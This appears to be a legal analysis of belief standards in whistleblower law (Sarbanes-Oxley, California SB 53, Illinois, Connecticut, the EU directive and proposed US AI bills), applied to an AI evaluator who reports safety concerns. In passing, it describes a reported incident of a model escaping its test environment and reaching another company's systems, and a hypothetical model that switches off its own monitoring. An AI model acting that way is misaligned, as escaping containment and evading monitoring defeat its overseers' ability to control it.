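The appeals court had thought her belief was reasonable, according to Fox News' *High Court Unanimously Rejects Sex Harassment Case*. Judges can therefore disagree about what a reasonable person could think, even when they agree on the facts. *Retaliation* (McGinley and Porter, 2020) contains a rewritten version of the opinion that gives more weight to the bias many women face at work. An AI company's lawyers are more likely to cite the original opinion to argue that one strange test result is too little to support a belief in catastrophic risk.

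Whether a belief must be reasonable also depends on the words of the statute. A rail safety law protects employees who report hazards "in good faith". In *Ziparo v. CSX*, a railway worker said that his supervisors' pressure to falsify work records was creating unsafe conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Courts Clarify Federal Railroad Safety Act Employee Protection*, the trial judge read "good faith" as requiring a reasonable belief and ruled against him. The Second Circuit reversed in 2021, holding that a good faith belief was enough. The court explained, in a passage reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, that the stricter test in Sarbanes-Oxley cases came from the words "reasonably believes". The decision supports a literal reading of the Illinois Whistleblower Act, although Illinois judges do not have to follow it.

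### How closely a report must match the law

For several years, an employee could have a reasonable belief under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and still lose because the report was not precise enough. In the 2006 case *Platone*, the Review Board required a report to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the laws the act lists. The phrase came from cases under a nuclear safety law, which protects "any other action" that carries out its purposes. Courts had used the phrase to limit that open-ended clause to nuclear safety. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has no such clause, but the Board copied the requirement. Several appeals courts followed, including the Fifth Circuit in *Allen*.

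*Sylvester* changed this. Kathy Sylvester and Theresa Neuschafer worked for Parexel, which tests drugs for their manufacturers. Neuschafer, a research nurse, noticed that patients' charts did not record when certain tests had taken place. A colleague filled the gaps with the current time. Both women reported this as false clinical data, and the study's coordinator told Neuschafer it was "no big deal". Sylvester later reported false times for blood samples too. Parexel fired both women within five months of their first reports.

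A Labor Department judge dismissed their claims, partly because their reports did not mention fraud, shareholders or the SEC. The Review Board reversed that decision and abandoned the "definitively and specifically" requirement. It also held that employees need not show every element of fraud, such as intent or financial loss, although a complaint about something trivial might still fail. The Board assumed that the two women's unproven account was true and sent the case back for a judge to hear the evidence.

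One judge in *Jeffrey Wiest v. Thomas Lynch*, a later appeals court case, criticized the change, writing that the women had complained about drug-testing rules and that the Board had in effect called this "good enough" as an allegation of securities fraud. The concern is fair, because if any misconduct that might eventually hurt a company's share price counted as fraud, the act's list of laws would mean very little.

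The Second Circuit limited this in *Nielsen*. Christian Nielsen managed fire engineers at AECOM, a publicly traded engineering company. He complained that one of them was letting fire safety designs be marked as approved without reviewing them. AECOM fired him after he told executives that he could not stay unless they resolved the problem. The court agreed with the Board that "definitively and specifically" was the wrong test, because many employees have no training in recognising illegal conduct. Nielsen still lost, because he had not said that any federal law required the reviews, or named a project or a hazard the designs affected. The court found the link to shareholder fraud "too tenuous" and said that a belief cannot be "wholly untethered" from the laws the act lists.

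Nielsen may well have been right about the designs, which were in his own field. He lost because he sued under a law about fraud, and his complaint did not connect the designs to fraud. An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake under SB 53 by reporting only that colleagues are careless about reviewing test results. She need not cite a section number, but she needs facts that connect her concern to a transparency violation or a catastrophic risk.

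California courts also don't require much legal precision from employees. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a deputy prosecutor had urged his superiors to drop a murder case because he doubted the evidence, but he had not told them that continuing would be illegal. A state appeals court let his claim go ahead because he could reasonably believe that continuing the prosecution would violate the defendant's right to due process. In *Kirkpatrick v. City of Oakland*, the judge rejected the city's argument that an employee's report about a police commissioner had to contain every element of the law she believed the commissioner had broken.

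### "Reasonable cause" in California

Section 1102.5 and SB 53 both use the phrase "reasonable cause to believe". The California Supreme Court held in *Kolla's* (2023) that this phrase "imposes a requirement of objective reasonableness".

After the California Court of Appeal decided *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), the law firm LCW warned that a case may depend on the difference between "reasonably believes" and "reasonable cause to believe". Vatalaro herself lost on other grounds, because the county proved that it would have acted anyway over her insubordination and dishonesty. Read literally, "reasonable cause to believe" could cover an employee who has good grounds for a belief but does not hold it. A later decision makes that reading hard to defend. According to Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*, the court said that section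 1102.5 "does not protect employees who do not believe" that they are disclosing a violation. Both steps of the federal test therefore apply in California too.

That later decision, *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce* (December 2025), shows how wrong an employee can be and still win. Manuel Contreras thought he earned less than colleagues who did similar work. According to CDF Labor Law's *Mistaken Legal Theory Still Triggers Whistleblower Protection* (2025), he researched his rights, read a state FAQ about the Equal Pay Act, and spoke to a deputy labor commissioner, who told him there might be a violation. Green Thumb fired him the day after he raised the issue.

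The Equal Pay Act forbids unequal pay only when the difference is based on sex, race or ethnicity. According to Lewitt Hackman's *Wage Complaints in California*, Contreras admitted at trial that he did not think any of these explained his pay. The jury awarded him more than $182,000, but the trial judge threw out the whistleblower verdict, reasoning that Contreras had relied on a law that did not exist.

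The appeals court restored it. An employee cannot rely on a nonexistent law, but Contreras had misread a real one. The judges said that they could see what the FAQ meant with their years of legal training, but that "a lay person with no formal legal training could easily misinterpret" it, as quoted by Fair Measures. Contreras had a tenth-grade education, according to the National Law Review, and Ogletree notes that several sections of the FAQ did not mention sex, race or ethnicity. The advice from a state official also helped him. An employee who had made the same mistake after a quick internet search would have had a weaker case.

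Contreras also benefited from having a jury decide what was reasonable. Juries usually decide this in federal court too, but a judge can end the case earlier if there is "no room for a reasonable difference of opinion". In *Veto v. Boeing* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, quoted that rule and upheld a judgment Boeing had won without a trial.

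The same court, the Ninth Circuit, was more favourable to the employee in *Killgore v. SpecPro* (2022), reviving the claim of a man who had raised possible violations of the federal law on environmental assessments. It confirmed that section 1102.5 covers reports made as part of the job, and added that several state courts had also protected reports made to the suspected wrongdoer. If judges read SB 53 the same way, the evaluator could be protected even if she took her concern to the manager who had decided to skip a safety test.

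### Reporting a danger or disagreeing with a policy

An employee who thinks managers have made a bad decision has not necessarily reported wrongdoing. The Federal Circuit wrote in White's case that the federal whistleblower law is not "a weapon in arguments over policy". The court thought the Air Force's standards might prove entirely appropriate, even if better ones were possible.

In White's second appeal in 2004, the court went further and held that disagreement with a policy can count as a report of gross mismanagement only if the policy's faults are "not debatable among reasonable people". An employee who reports gross mismanagement therefore loses if reasonable people could defend the managers' choice, whereas an employee who reports a violation of law can succeed even if other reasonable people would have read the evidence differently.

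The Federal Circuit's *Chianelli v. Environmental Protection Agency* concerned an employee who lost in this way. A judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board, relying partly on White's case, had found that the employee's differences with the agency's regional managers were "solely" about environmental policy.

Warnings about danger are judged by a different test from reports of mismanagement. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that staff shortages were putting the public at risk. The Merit Systems Protection Board treated this as a debatable disagreement about policy and rejected her claim. In 2008 the Federal Circuit held that the Board had used the wrong test, because the rule from White's case was about mismanagement and Chambers had reported a danger to public safety. Every staffing decision is a policy choice, so the Board's approach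 would have protected very few safety warnings.

In 2012, Congress wrote the disinterested observer test into the federal law. It also excluded communications about lawful policy decisions from protection, unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication reveals a violation of law, a danger to the public or another listed wrong. A report that criticises a policy can therefore still be protected if it also discloses one of the listed wrongs.

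The same complaint can often be described either way. In *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (California Court of Appeal, 2012), a college dean had objected to four of her superiors' actions. She said, for example, that it was illegal to let students register while they owed fees and to stop asking applicants about their citizenship. Her supervisor reprimanded her for seeking a legal opinion and for trying to "cast [herself] in the role of a whistleblower", and the college later removed her as dean. At trial, the judge borrowed several limits from federal law and told the jury that "debatable differences of opinion concerning policy matters" were not disclosures. The jury found for the college, but the appeals court held that three of the judge's instructions were wrong and ordered a new trial.

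Her objections to the rules on fees and citizenship were about policy, but the two sides' legal experts disagreed at trial about whether those rules were lawful. That disagreement is good evidence that a reasonable dean could have thought they weren't. California's standard jury instruction for these cases, CACI 4603, now includes an optional passage stating that the law protects employees only if they reasonably believe a policy is illegal, not merely unwise or wasteful.

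The state AI laws do not cover mismanagement. A report from the evaluator that the company should delay a launch by a month because competitors test for longer is an opinion about policy. But if she writes that the company skipped a test its published safety framework requires, she has reported a possible violation of SB 53, even if her real aim is to delay the launch. A report that the model can escape monitoring is harder to classify. The company may say it has weighed the risk and accepted it, but that would not defeat her claim if she reasonably believed the risk met the law's definition of a catastrophic one, because SB 53, unlike the federal rule on mismanagement, does not require the danger to be beyond debate.

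### Why experts face a stricter test

Whether a report is reasonable can depend on which employee makes it. Laura Waldon, one of the three employees in *Allen*, was a certified public accountant. The company's internal reports led her to worry that Stewart Enterprises was recording sales revenue too early, contrary to guidance from the SEC's staff. But she knew the company did not send those reports to the SEC, and she admitted they did not have to follow the guidance. She could have checked the financial statements that did have to follow it, because they were public.

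The Fifth Circuit judged Waldon's belief "from the perspective of an accounting expert" and ruled against her. It expressly left open whether a layperson who made the same complaint would have won. The court said that reasonable minds could disagree about her belief, and it deferred to the judge who had heard the witnesses. If that judge had found for Waldon, the appeals court might have upheld that finding too.

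The Employment Law Group, which represents employees, complained that the court seemed to be requiring whistleblowers "to become experts in securities law". That overstates the decision, since Waldon was already an expert and her own testimony did much to undermine her case. But the firm is right that expertise creates a burden, because an expert is more likely to know which document would settle the question and where to find it. According to JD Supra, the Fifth Circuit also considered an employee's accounting training and SEC reporting experience when it ruled against him in a later case.

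Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal took a similar view in *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg* (2012), a case about a doctor's allegations. It gave the example of a healthy young man who dies during a simple operation. A lay observer might reasonably believe that the surgical team had failed in its duty, but an experienced surgeon who knows the operation's risks and what happened in the theatre might have no reasonable basis for that belief. The tribunal also said that insiders' views deserve respect because insiders know far more about their organisations than outsiders do.

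Expertise can therefore help or hurt an AI evaluator. She may recognise a dangerous pattern in logs that would mean nothing to a lawyer or a recruiter, and she can explain to a jury why it worried her. But if evaluators know that the test software often loses its connection to the monitoring program, she must take that into account, even though a recruiter who saw the same logs would have no reason to think of it.

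She is an expert in testing models, but probably not in law. *Contreras* suggests that a jury should judge her reading of SB 53 as a layperson's, even if it holds her to a higher standard for her reading of the logs. The company's policy staff might not get the same allowance, because someone who helped write the safety framework would struggle to argue that they had misunderstood what it required.

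This stricter test is hard to avoid under SB 53, because most covered employees are likely to be specialists. A court would more easily forgive the recruiter's mistake about the logs, but the recruiter is not a covered employee and would have to rely on section 1102.5.

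## The case for one reasonable-belief standard for every report

Many supporters of AI whistleblower laws want the courts' two-step test, a sincere belief with reasonable grounds, to apply to every report, whether the employee sends it to a manager or a prosecutor. The main AI whistleblower bill in the U.S. Congress takes this approach, as does the European Union. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the bill by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), lists a reasonable-belief standard as best practice. They wrote it for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), which had compared whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions.

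### Why supporters want a single test

EU lawmakers set out much of the case in the preamble to their 2019 Whistleblower Directive. An employee who reports something inaccurate "by honest mistake" keeps her protection, and her motive for reporting is irrelevant. Requiring reasonable grounds is "an essential safeguard against malicious and frivolous or abusive reports". On this view, the law should protect the evaluator even if her warning proves wrong, but not a colleague who hears a rumour that the model has escaped and passes it to a regulator as fact.

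The argument about abusive reports is weaker than it looks. According to the preamble, the safeguard works by excluding people who knowingly report false information, but Michigan's rule against known falsehoods would exclude them too. A reasonableness test also excludes sincere people with poor grounds, so its supporters need to show that their reports do enough harm to justify leaving them unprotected. The preamble contains no argument for this beyond a remark that protection should not extend to "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay".

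Supporters can also point to decades of case law. Congress wrote "reasonably believes" into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and judges have since worked out how to treat an employee's training, the checks she could have made and her mistakes about the law. A lawyer can therefore give an AI employee useful advice before she reports. Some early rulings hurt employees, but the Labor Department's Review Board no longer requires reports to be legally precise, and judges could make new mistakes in interpreting a new phrase.

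Unlike the state AI laws' split standard, a single test also lets the employee choose whom to tell without changing what she must believe. If her evidence is good enough for a report to her manager on Monday, it is good enough for a report to the attorney general on Friday.

However, this argument supports uniformity, which lawmakers could also achieve by requiring only an honest belief for every report. A single standard must be strict enough for an accusation that brings prosecutors into the company and lenient enough for a worried question to a manager. Supporters think reasonable belief meets both requirements.

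Gitau and colleagues would extend the standard further by having the federal bill protect an employee who refuses an order she reasonably believes would break federal law or a state AI law. That test is much easier to meet than the rule OSHA applies to truck drivers, which requires an actual violation.

### Two ways to qualify under the Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties, covers current and former employees and contractors, who may report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a serious danger. The bill uses the same words for reports to regulators, prosecutors, members of Congress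 and supervisors.

The bill protects information about either problem, "or any conduct that the covered individual reasonably believes constitutes" one. An employee therefore qualifies if the problem was real or if she meets the familiar reasonable-belief test. If the problem was real, the bill sets no belief condition, so it does not matter how good her grounds were.

Suppose a security engineer has a hunch, but no real evidence, that someone has left a model's weights exposed. He tells a regulator, and his employer fires him. An investigator then finds the weights on an unprotected server. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee with such thin grounds would probably lose. Under the Senate bill's wording, the engineer should win because he was right. He would lose only if he was wrong and also lacked a sincere, reasonable belief.

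The first route could also help an employee who hands over a document without understanding it, or who admits in testimony that she had no view on whether the company had broken the law. A similar admission defeated the claim in *Allen*. New York's old statute required an actual violation, but here an actual violation is an alternative way to qualify for protection, so including it can only help the employee.

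It is less clear how often the first route would help. The employee would have to prove the violation, and the company usually holds the documents. If the report concerned a danger and the company quietly fixed the problem, nobody may ever establish how serious it was. Most whistleblowers would probably rely on reasonable belief and use the first route as a backup. Gitau and colleagues say the bill "holds employees" to a reasonable-belief standard. That is right for employees who turn out to be mistaken, but it understates what the bill offers those who turn out to be right.

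The U.S. Senate bill also protects an employee who makes a reasonable mistake about whom to tell inside the company. She may report to anyone there who she "reasonably believes" has the authority to investigate or deal with the problem. California's AI law protects a report to a colleague only if the colleague actually has that authority.

### The words "failure to appropriately respond"

Grassley's bill covers dangers as well as violations because some of the risks that worry AI employees break no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in June 2024. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts.

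The bill protects a report of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about the response. They say that no other federal whistleblower law has this wording and that it creates "a double evidentiary burden", because the whistleblower must establish the danger and also show that the company dealt with it badly. Since the bill does not define an appropriate response, an employer could point to any response, "however cosmetic", and argue that the employee had nothing to report. Without this wording, the clause would match the law for federal employees, whose phrase "substantial and specific danger" judges have interpreted for three decades.

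Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If Congress deleted the disputed words, an employee who had foreseen this and warned a federal agency would need to reasonably believe that the model posed a substantial and specific danger. If Congress kept them, she would also need to reasonably believe that the precautions were inadequate. The company could answer that it had isolated the test environment and that other experts thought this was enough. The case would then resemble the policy disputes that federal employees lose when they report mismanagement.

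Gitau and colleagues overstate the problem slightly. A whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the poor response only under the first route. Under the second, she would need a reasonable belief in both, so a cosmetic response would not automatically defeat her claim. Even so, an evaluator who knows exactly what happened in a test may not know what executives did about it afterwards, so she could have excellent grounds for believing in the danger but poor grounds for believing that they had mishandled it.

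The wording also creates a timing problem, which may be more serious. When the evaluator first tells her manager about the danger, nobody has had a chance to respond, so there is no failure to respond for her to report. Read literally, the bill would not protect this first warning unless it also concerned a security vulnerability or a breach of federal law, though it would protect a second complaint made after the company had done too little. She could cite *Sylvester*, which allows for violations that have not happened yet, but she would need reason to think that her managers were likely to ignore her. The belief standard is the same for every channel, but in practice an employee who raises a danger internally as early as she can would have the weakest claim.

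The sponsors seem to have chosen this approach deliberately. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Coons, 2025) describes the bill as protecting disclosures of violations or of "failures to respond to substantial dangers". This approach has some logic, since developers test models to find dangers, and a company that finds one and fixes it has done nothing wrong. But a retaliation law only stops the company from punishing the employee who pointed out the danger, and a company that responded well has no good reason to do that.

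### The other proposals in Congress

The Senate referred Grassley's bill to its labor committee in May 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes before then. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also tried to attach its protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment, SA 6115, on June 24 as "ordered to lie on the table", which means it was put on file without a vote. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections "nearly identical" to those in the 2025 bill and say it also uses a reasonable-belief standard.

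U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June 2026. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a ban on retaliation against employees and contractors for "lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law". Taken literally, this would protect only reports of actual violations. It is more likely shorthand, because Sayidali and colleagues credit the draft, "to an extent", with the same strengths as Grassley's bill, including its belief standard. The summary does not mention dangers that break no law.

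The draft could also affect the states' split standard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft does not require an anonymous internal channel, so it needs no second, lower standard. For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the Forum expects the greatest effect on laws like those of California and Illinois. If judges decided that the override covered the whistleblower sections, employees would have to rely on general whistleblower statutes, which the draft leaves in force. Employees in Illinois already have to do this when they sue.

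Obernolte also wrote the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of AI developers. The July text defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. If a whistleblower protection depended on this definition, employees would need reasonable grounds for an estimate of the harm, the same difficulty they face in California. Grassley's "substantial and specific danger" has no such threshold.

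*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that, after the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the bill and have a committee take it up in September. Trahan has since put forward a revised version. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reported that neither proposal had become law by December 4, 2026.

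### The European version

Article 6 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive already sets the single belief standard that Grassley's bill would bring to American AI companies. The standard covers both reports inside the company and reports to a public authority, and the employee may go straight to the authority. Disclosures to the public must meet further conditions. Each member state must pass a national law that is at least as generous to employees as the directive, so an AI employee in Paris would sue under French law.

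The employee must have had "reasonable grounds to believe" two things. The first is that the information was true at the time of reporting. The directive defines information on breaches to include "reasonable suspicions" about breaches that have occurred or are very likely to occur, so this requirement is less strict than substantial truth, though it sounds similar. If the evaluator writes that the model may have switched off its monitoring, and attaches the logs, she needs reasonable grounds for a suspicion. She may need more if she writes that the model certainly did it on purpose.

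The second thing is that the information fell within the directive's scope, meaning the areas of EU law that it covers. This protects people who make reasonable mistakes about the law. For example, the EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and it presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. An employee might report that her company had skipped the required risk assessment, then learn that the model fell just short of the threshold and there was no breach. She would keep her protection if she had good reason to think the duty applied. Judges gave California employees a similar allowance for legal mistakes in *Contreras*, but the EU wrote it into Article 6.

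Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to reports of infringements of that act. It applies from August 2, 2026, the act's general date of application. The "digital omnibus", a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would have delayed many of the duties for high-risk AI systems but left Article 87 unchanged. Such a delay can still affect whistleblowers, because a company can't breach a duty before it applies, and an employee who knows the date will struggle to show reasonable grounds for believing there was a breach.

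Unlike Grassley's bill, Article 87 has no separate category for dangers. An employee must connect her concern to a rule in the AI Act or in another field that the directive covers, such as product safety. That may not be hard, since developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a serious danger that the company has ignored will often be a breach. The EU's Code of Practice explains how these developers can comply. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, the code includes whistleblower protections, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among its signatories.

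### Judgment after the event

The main objection to a reasonableness test is that people who were not there apply it afterwards. An employee may have to decide within a few days whether to report, with only part of the evidence. A jury may judge her belief years later, after both sides have searched the company's files and an engineer has found an innocent explanation. Jurors who know that nothing terrible happened may struggle to see why she was so worried. And if she can't predict what they will decide, she may stay silent even when the law would have protected her.

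Sayidali and colleagues support the reasonable-belief standard. In asking for clearer rules on confidentiality agreements and on shares that a company can withhold, they write that employees should not have to "gamble that a judge will side with them years later", but a reasonableness test involves a similar gamble. They also cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that sweeping confidentiality agreements deter reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know that. Uncertainty about a belief standard could plausibly deter reports too.

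Supporters can reply that the test already rules out hindsight, which the EU directive makes explicit with the words "at the time of reporting". Grassley's bill also lets an employee take her case to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided it within 180 days, and gives her a right to a jury there. A jury may be more sympathetic than a judge to an employee who had to act quickly.

Other standards have the same problem to some degree. Even if the law required only an honest belief, jurors would have to decide years later whether the employee was sincere, and they would probably ask whether her story made sense. But when she is deciding whether to speak, she knows whether she believes her own report, while she can only guess whether strangers will find that belief reasonable.

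The Senate bill's first route reduces this risk when later events prove the employee right, because she can rely on them however weak her evidence was at the time. If they prove her wrong, the court should disregard them and look only at what she knew then. But the words "failure to appropriately respond" put her at a disadvantage, because jurors who know that no disaster followed may conclude that the company's response was good enough.

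## The case for protecting any honest belief

An honest-belief standard would spare the evaluator that risk, because jurors would not have to decide whether a reasonable colleague could have agreed with her.

One argument for this standard is that employees often see only part of a problem. At an AI company, an engineer may notice that someone has disabled a log, while an evaluator on another team gets a strange test result. Neither fact alone is a good reason to think the model is dangerous, but together they might be. The company can connect them only if both employees speak up, and under a reasonableness test each would take some personal risk by doing so.

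A company can also check many weak reports quickly. If the evaluator is wrong about her logs, an engineer might find the fault in the test software in an afternoon. If she is right and says nothing, the company may release a model that can switch off its own monitoring. So the company should want to hear from her even if she is probably wrong. This argument is much stronger for internal reports than for reports to prosecutors, who cannot simply rerun the test.

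Uncertainty about what a jury will decide may also silence employees whom a reasonableness test would protect. The evaluator would be risking her career over a danger that mostly threatens other people, so even a modest chance of losing might keep her quiet. The test may even deter the wrong employees, since a careful evaluator who knows how often test results mislead will doubt her own grounds more than an overconfident colleague will. (All this assumes that employees, or their lawyers, know which standard applies.)

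### How Illinois changed its standard

Illinois has used both standards. Until the end of 2024, the main section of its Whistleblower Act, *740 ILCS 174/15*, protected employees who gave information to a government agency, or in a court or similar proceeding, if they had "reasonable cause to believe" that it disclosed a violation of law. *Public Act 103-0867*, in force since January 1, 2025, replaced that phrase with "good faith belief". It also extended the section to cover reports made to supervisors and reports of dangers that don't violate any law.

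The change was even greater for employees who refuse to take part in something they think is illegal. The old act protected a refusal only if the activity actually "would result in a violation". The employee now needs only a good faith belief that it would.

Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul sought the change, and Representative Marcus Evans introduced it as House Bill 5561 in February 2024. *Bill Status of HB 5561 103rd General Assembly* (2024), the legislature's record, shows that the bill contained "good faith belief" from the start. In *Attorney General Raoul Announces Legislation to Expand Worker Protections Against Retaliation*, Raoul said the state must "encourage workers to step up and report dangerous or unlawful practices". But he listed only three aims for the bill, and the belief standard was not among them: protecting reports made to the employer, widening the definition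 of retaliation, and letting his office sue employers.

Nobody raised it in the House debate on May 14, 2024 either, according to the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2024). Evans said that Illinois judges had historically protected both internal and external whistleblowers, but that the existing statute covered only external ones and might have displaced the older protection. He wanted employees and employers to "resolve issues on the front end", with government as the last resort. That resembles the argument that checks take little effort, but Evans used it to explain why the law should cover internal reports, not to defend a lower belief standard.

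Opponents objected mainly to the cost. The bill offered employees back pay with 9% interest, up to $10,000 in further damages and a $10,000 penalty paid by the employer. Representative Ugaste argued that such sums would deter business, and he saw no need for the attorney general to join lawsuits that had been private.

FastDemocracy's *Whistleblower Act* (2024), a web page that tracks the bill, lists the lobbyists' positions. The state nurses' association and a local union of operating engineers supported the bill. The National Federation of Independent Business opposed it in both chambers. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce opposed it in March but took no position by late May. Between those dates, Evans changed the damages and added a defence for employers who acted "solely" for reasons unrelated to the employee's rights under the act. He left the belief standard unchanged, so that standard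 was probably not the Chamber's main concern.

The bill passed the House by 71 votes to 38 and the Senate by 44 to 15. Supporters of an honest-belief standard can point out that a large state adopted it with little resistance, but the House debate shows no sign that lawmakers had compared it with the standard it replaced. The Illinois General Assembly's current text shows that lawmakers have since added to the same section without changing the phrase.

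### How courts have read "good faith belief"

No court appears to have defined the phrase yet. The National Law Review's *Amended Illinois Whistleblower Act Increases Protections for Internal Reports* (2025) suggested that if the phrase required only honesty, employees would find it easier to satisfy than the Sarbanes-Oxley test. The article noted that an unrelated Illinois rule defines good faith as honesty in fact, but that the term can also refer to a "legitimate intent", which would make the employee's motive relevant.

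The most relevant ruling so far is *Akins v. Appraisal Institute* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Alissa Akins was director of education at the Appraisal Institute, which tests aspiring real estate appraisers. According to her complaint, she discovered that it had misreported exam scores for years and that states had licensed people improperly as a result. She reported this to the chief executive and the board's president, who told her to do nothing. She then asked the chief executive to take her signature off course certificates. The Institute fired her in December 2024.

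The Institute asked the judge to dismiss the case because Akins had not described the alleged fraud in enough detail. He refused, writing that she had to plead "only that she had a good-faith belief that fraud occurred". This confirms that an employee need not show actual fraud. But the Institute had not argued that her belief was unreasonable, so the judge did not have to decide whether an honest but unreasonable belief would be enough. He also quoted, without comment, a 2015 test of whether the activity "would result in a violation", wording that the amendment had replaced. His choice of words is therefore weak evidence that any honest belief is protected.

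In *Kalmick v. Curaleaf, Inc* (2026), another judge of the same court did not need to interpret the new phrase, because both sides agreed that the old version applied. Matthew Kalmick was a compliance director at a cannabis company. The judge held that the act protects people whose job is to report problems, which would help the evaluator in Illinois. Illinois has kept the stricter phrase only in section 10 of the act, which concerns company policies that block reports, and the judge held that employees cannot sue under that section.

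An honest-belief standard might have helped two employees who lost under a reasonableness test. In a 2017 order on the Illinois Courts website, an appeals court rejected a whistleblower claim against the Chicago Housing Authority because it was "unreasonable" for the employee to believe she was reporting a violation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), a federal judge in Illinois ruled against a property broker under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because the amount of money at issue was too small for a reasonable belief that there was shareholder fraud. Under an honest-belief standard, each employer would have needed a different argument, such as that the employee did not believe her own report.

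### Connecticut's rule and the burden of proof

Connecticut's general whistleblower statute, section 31-51m, is more lenient still, since it covers mere suspicions and excludes only reports the employee knows to be false. This standard differs from a good faith requirement in what the employee must think and probably in who must prove it.

Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that the company has broken the law, and says so in her report. In Illinois, the company could argue that, by her own account, she did not believe there was a violation. A colleague who saw the same evidence and convinced himself that the company broke the law would have a stronger claim, although her report was more accurate. Her claim might be stronger if she reported a danger instead, because she could sincerely believe that a 40% chance of something terrible is dangerous. In Connecticut she would not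 need that argument, because she suspects a violation and does not know that her report is false. The Connecticut rule suits employees who see only part of a problem and so often have a suspicion but not yet a belief.

The burden of proof matters when the evidence of sincerity is evenly balanced. In Illinois, a good faith belief is part of what makes a disclosure protected. The act does not say who must prove it, but employees normally have to prove each part of their claim. In Connecticut, knowing falsehood is an exception to the protection, and whoever relies on an exception usually has to prove it applies. So the evaluator there would probably have to show only that she reported a suspected violation, and the company would then have to prove that she knew the report was false.

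The table assumes that she reports a violation of law to a public body and that judges allocate the burden of proof this way.

| What the jury concludes about the evaluator | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| She believed the report | Protected | Protected |
| She suspected a violation but thought it unlikely | Doubtful | Protected |
| She passed on a rumour and had no view | Not protected | Probably protected |
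| The jury cannot tell whether she was sincere | Not protected | Protected |
| She knew the report was false | Not protected | Not protected |

The third row shows the drawback of the Connecticut rule, which can protect an employee who repeats gossip without caring whether it is true. The argument about reports that are easy to check does not justify this. Section 31-51m applies to reports to public bodies, not to a private employer's managers, so Connecticut applies its most lenient standard to the reports that usually take the most work to check.

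The Connecticut General Assembly nevertheless used this rule in its 2026 AI act. Besides the clauses on reasonable cause and good faith, the act bars frontier developers from having a policy of punishing any employee for activity that section 31-51m(b) protects. One section of the act therefore relies on three different belief standards.

### Whether sincerity and reasonableness converge in court

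The choice between honest and reasonable belief may matter less in court than in theory. Jurors cannot observe what an employee believed, so they have to infer it, partly from whether the belief made sense. If the evaluator still insists that the model acted deliberately after an engineer has shown her the faulty code and rerun the test, jurors may decide that she does not really believe it. Experts are especially vulnerable to this inference, because jurors might accept that a recruiter had misunderstood the logs but suspect that an experienced evaluator who made the same claim was lying.

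The two standards would still give different results in some cases where an employee is clearly sincere but clearly wrong. If the evaluator had asked for three more reruns, written long messages explaining why the engineer's fix proved nothing, and turned down a promotion to keep investigating, jurors might think her stubborn but would have little reason to think her dishonest.

The choice of standard also affects whether a case reaches a jury. A judge has less scope to rule against an employee before trial when the only issue is sincerity. Her testimony that she believed the report is evidence, and judges generally let jurors decide whether a witness is truthful. To win before trial, the employer would usually need something like the admissions in *Allen*, where employees testified that they had never thought the errors were deliberate.

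The rail safety case *Ziparo* shows that the two standards can differ in practice, because the appeals court had reason to correct the trial judge's reading of "good faith".

Partial convergence is also a reply to the objection that the honest-belief standard would protect absurd reports. The more absurd a report is, the less likely jurors are to accept that the employee believed it. The standard would therefore help fewer employees than its wording suggests, but it would also protect fewer bad reports.

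### Attacks on the employee's honesty

Cass Casper, a lawyer who represents employees, told Illinois Lawyer Now that the Illinois amendment was "a loss for workers", because employers can now argue in every case that the employee did not report in good faith.

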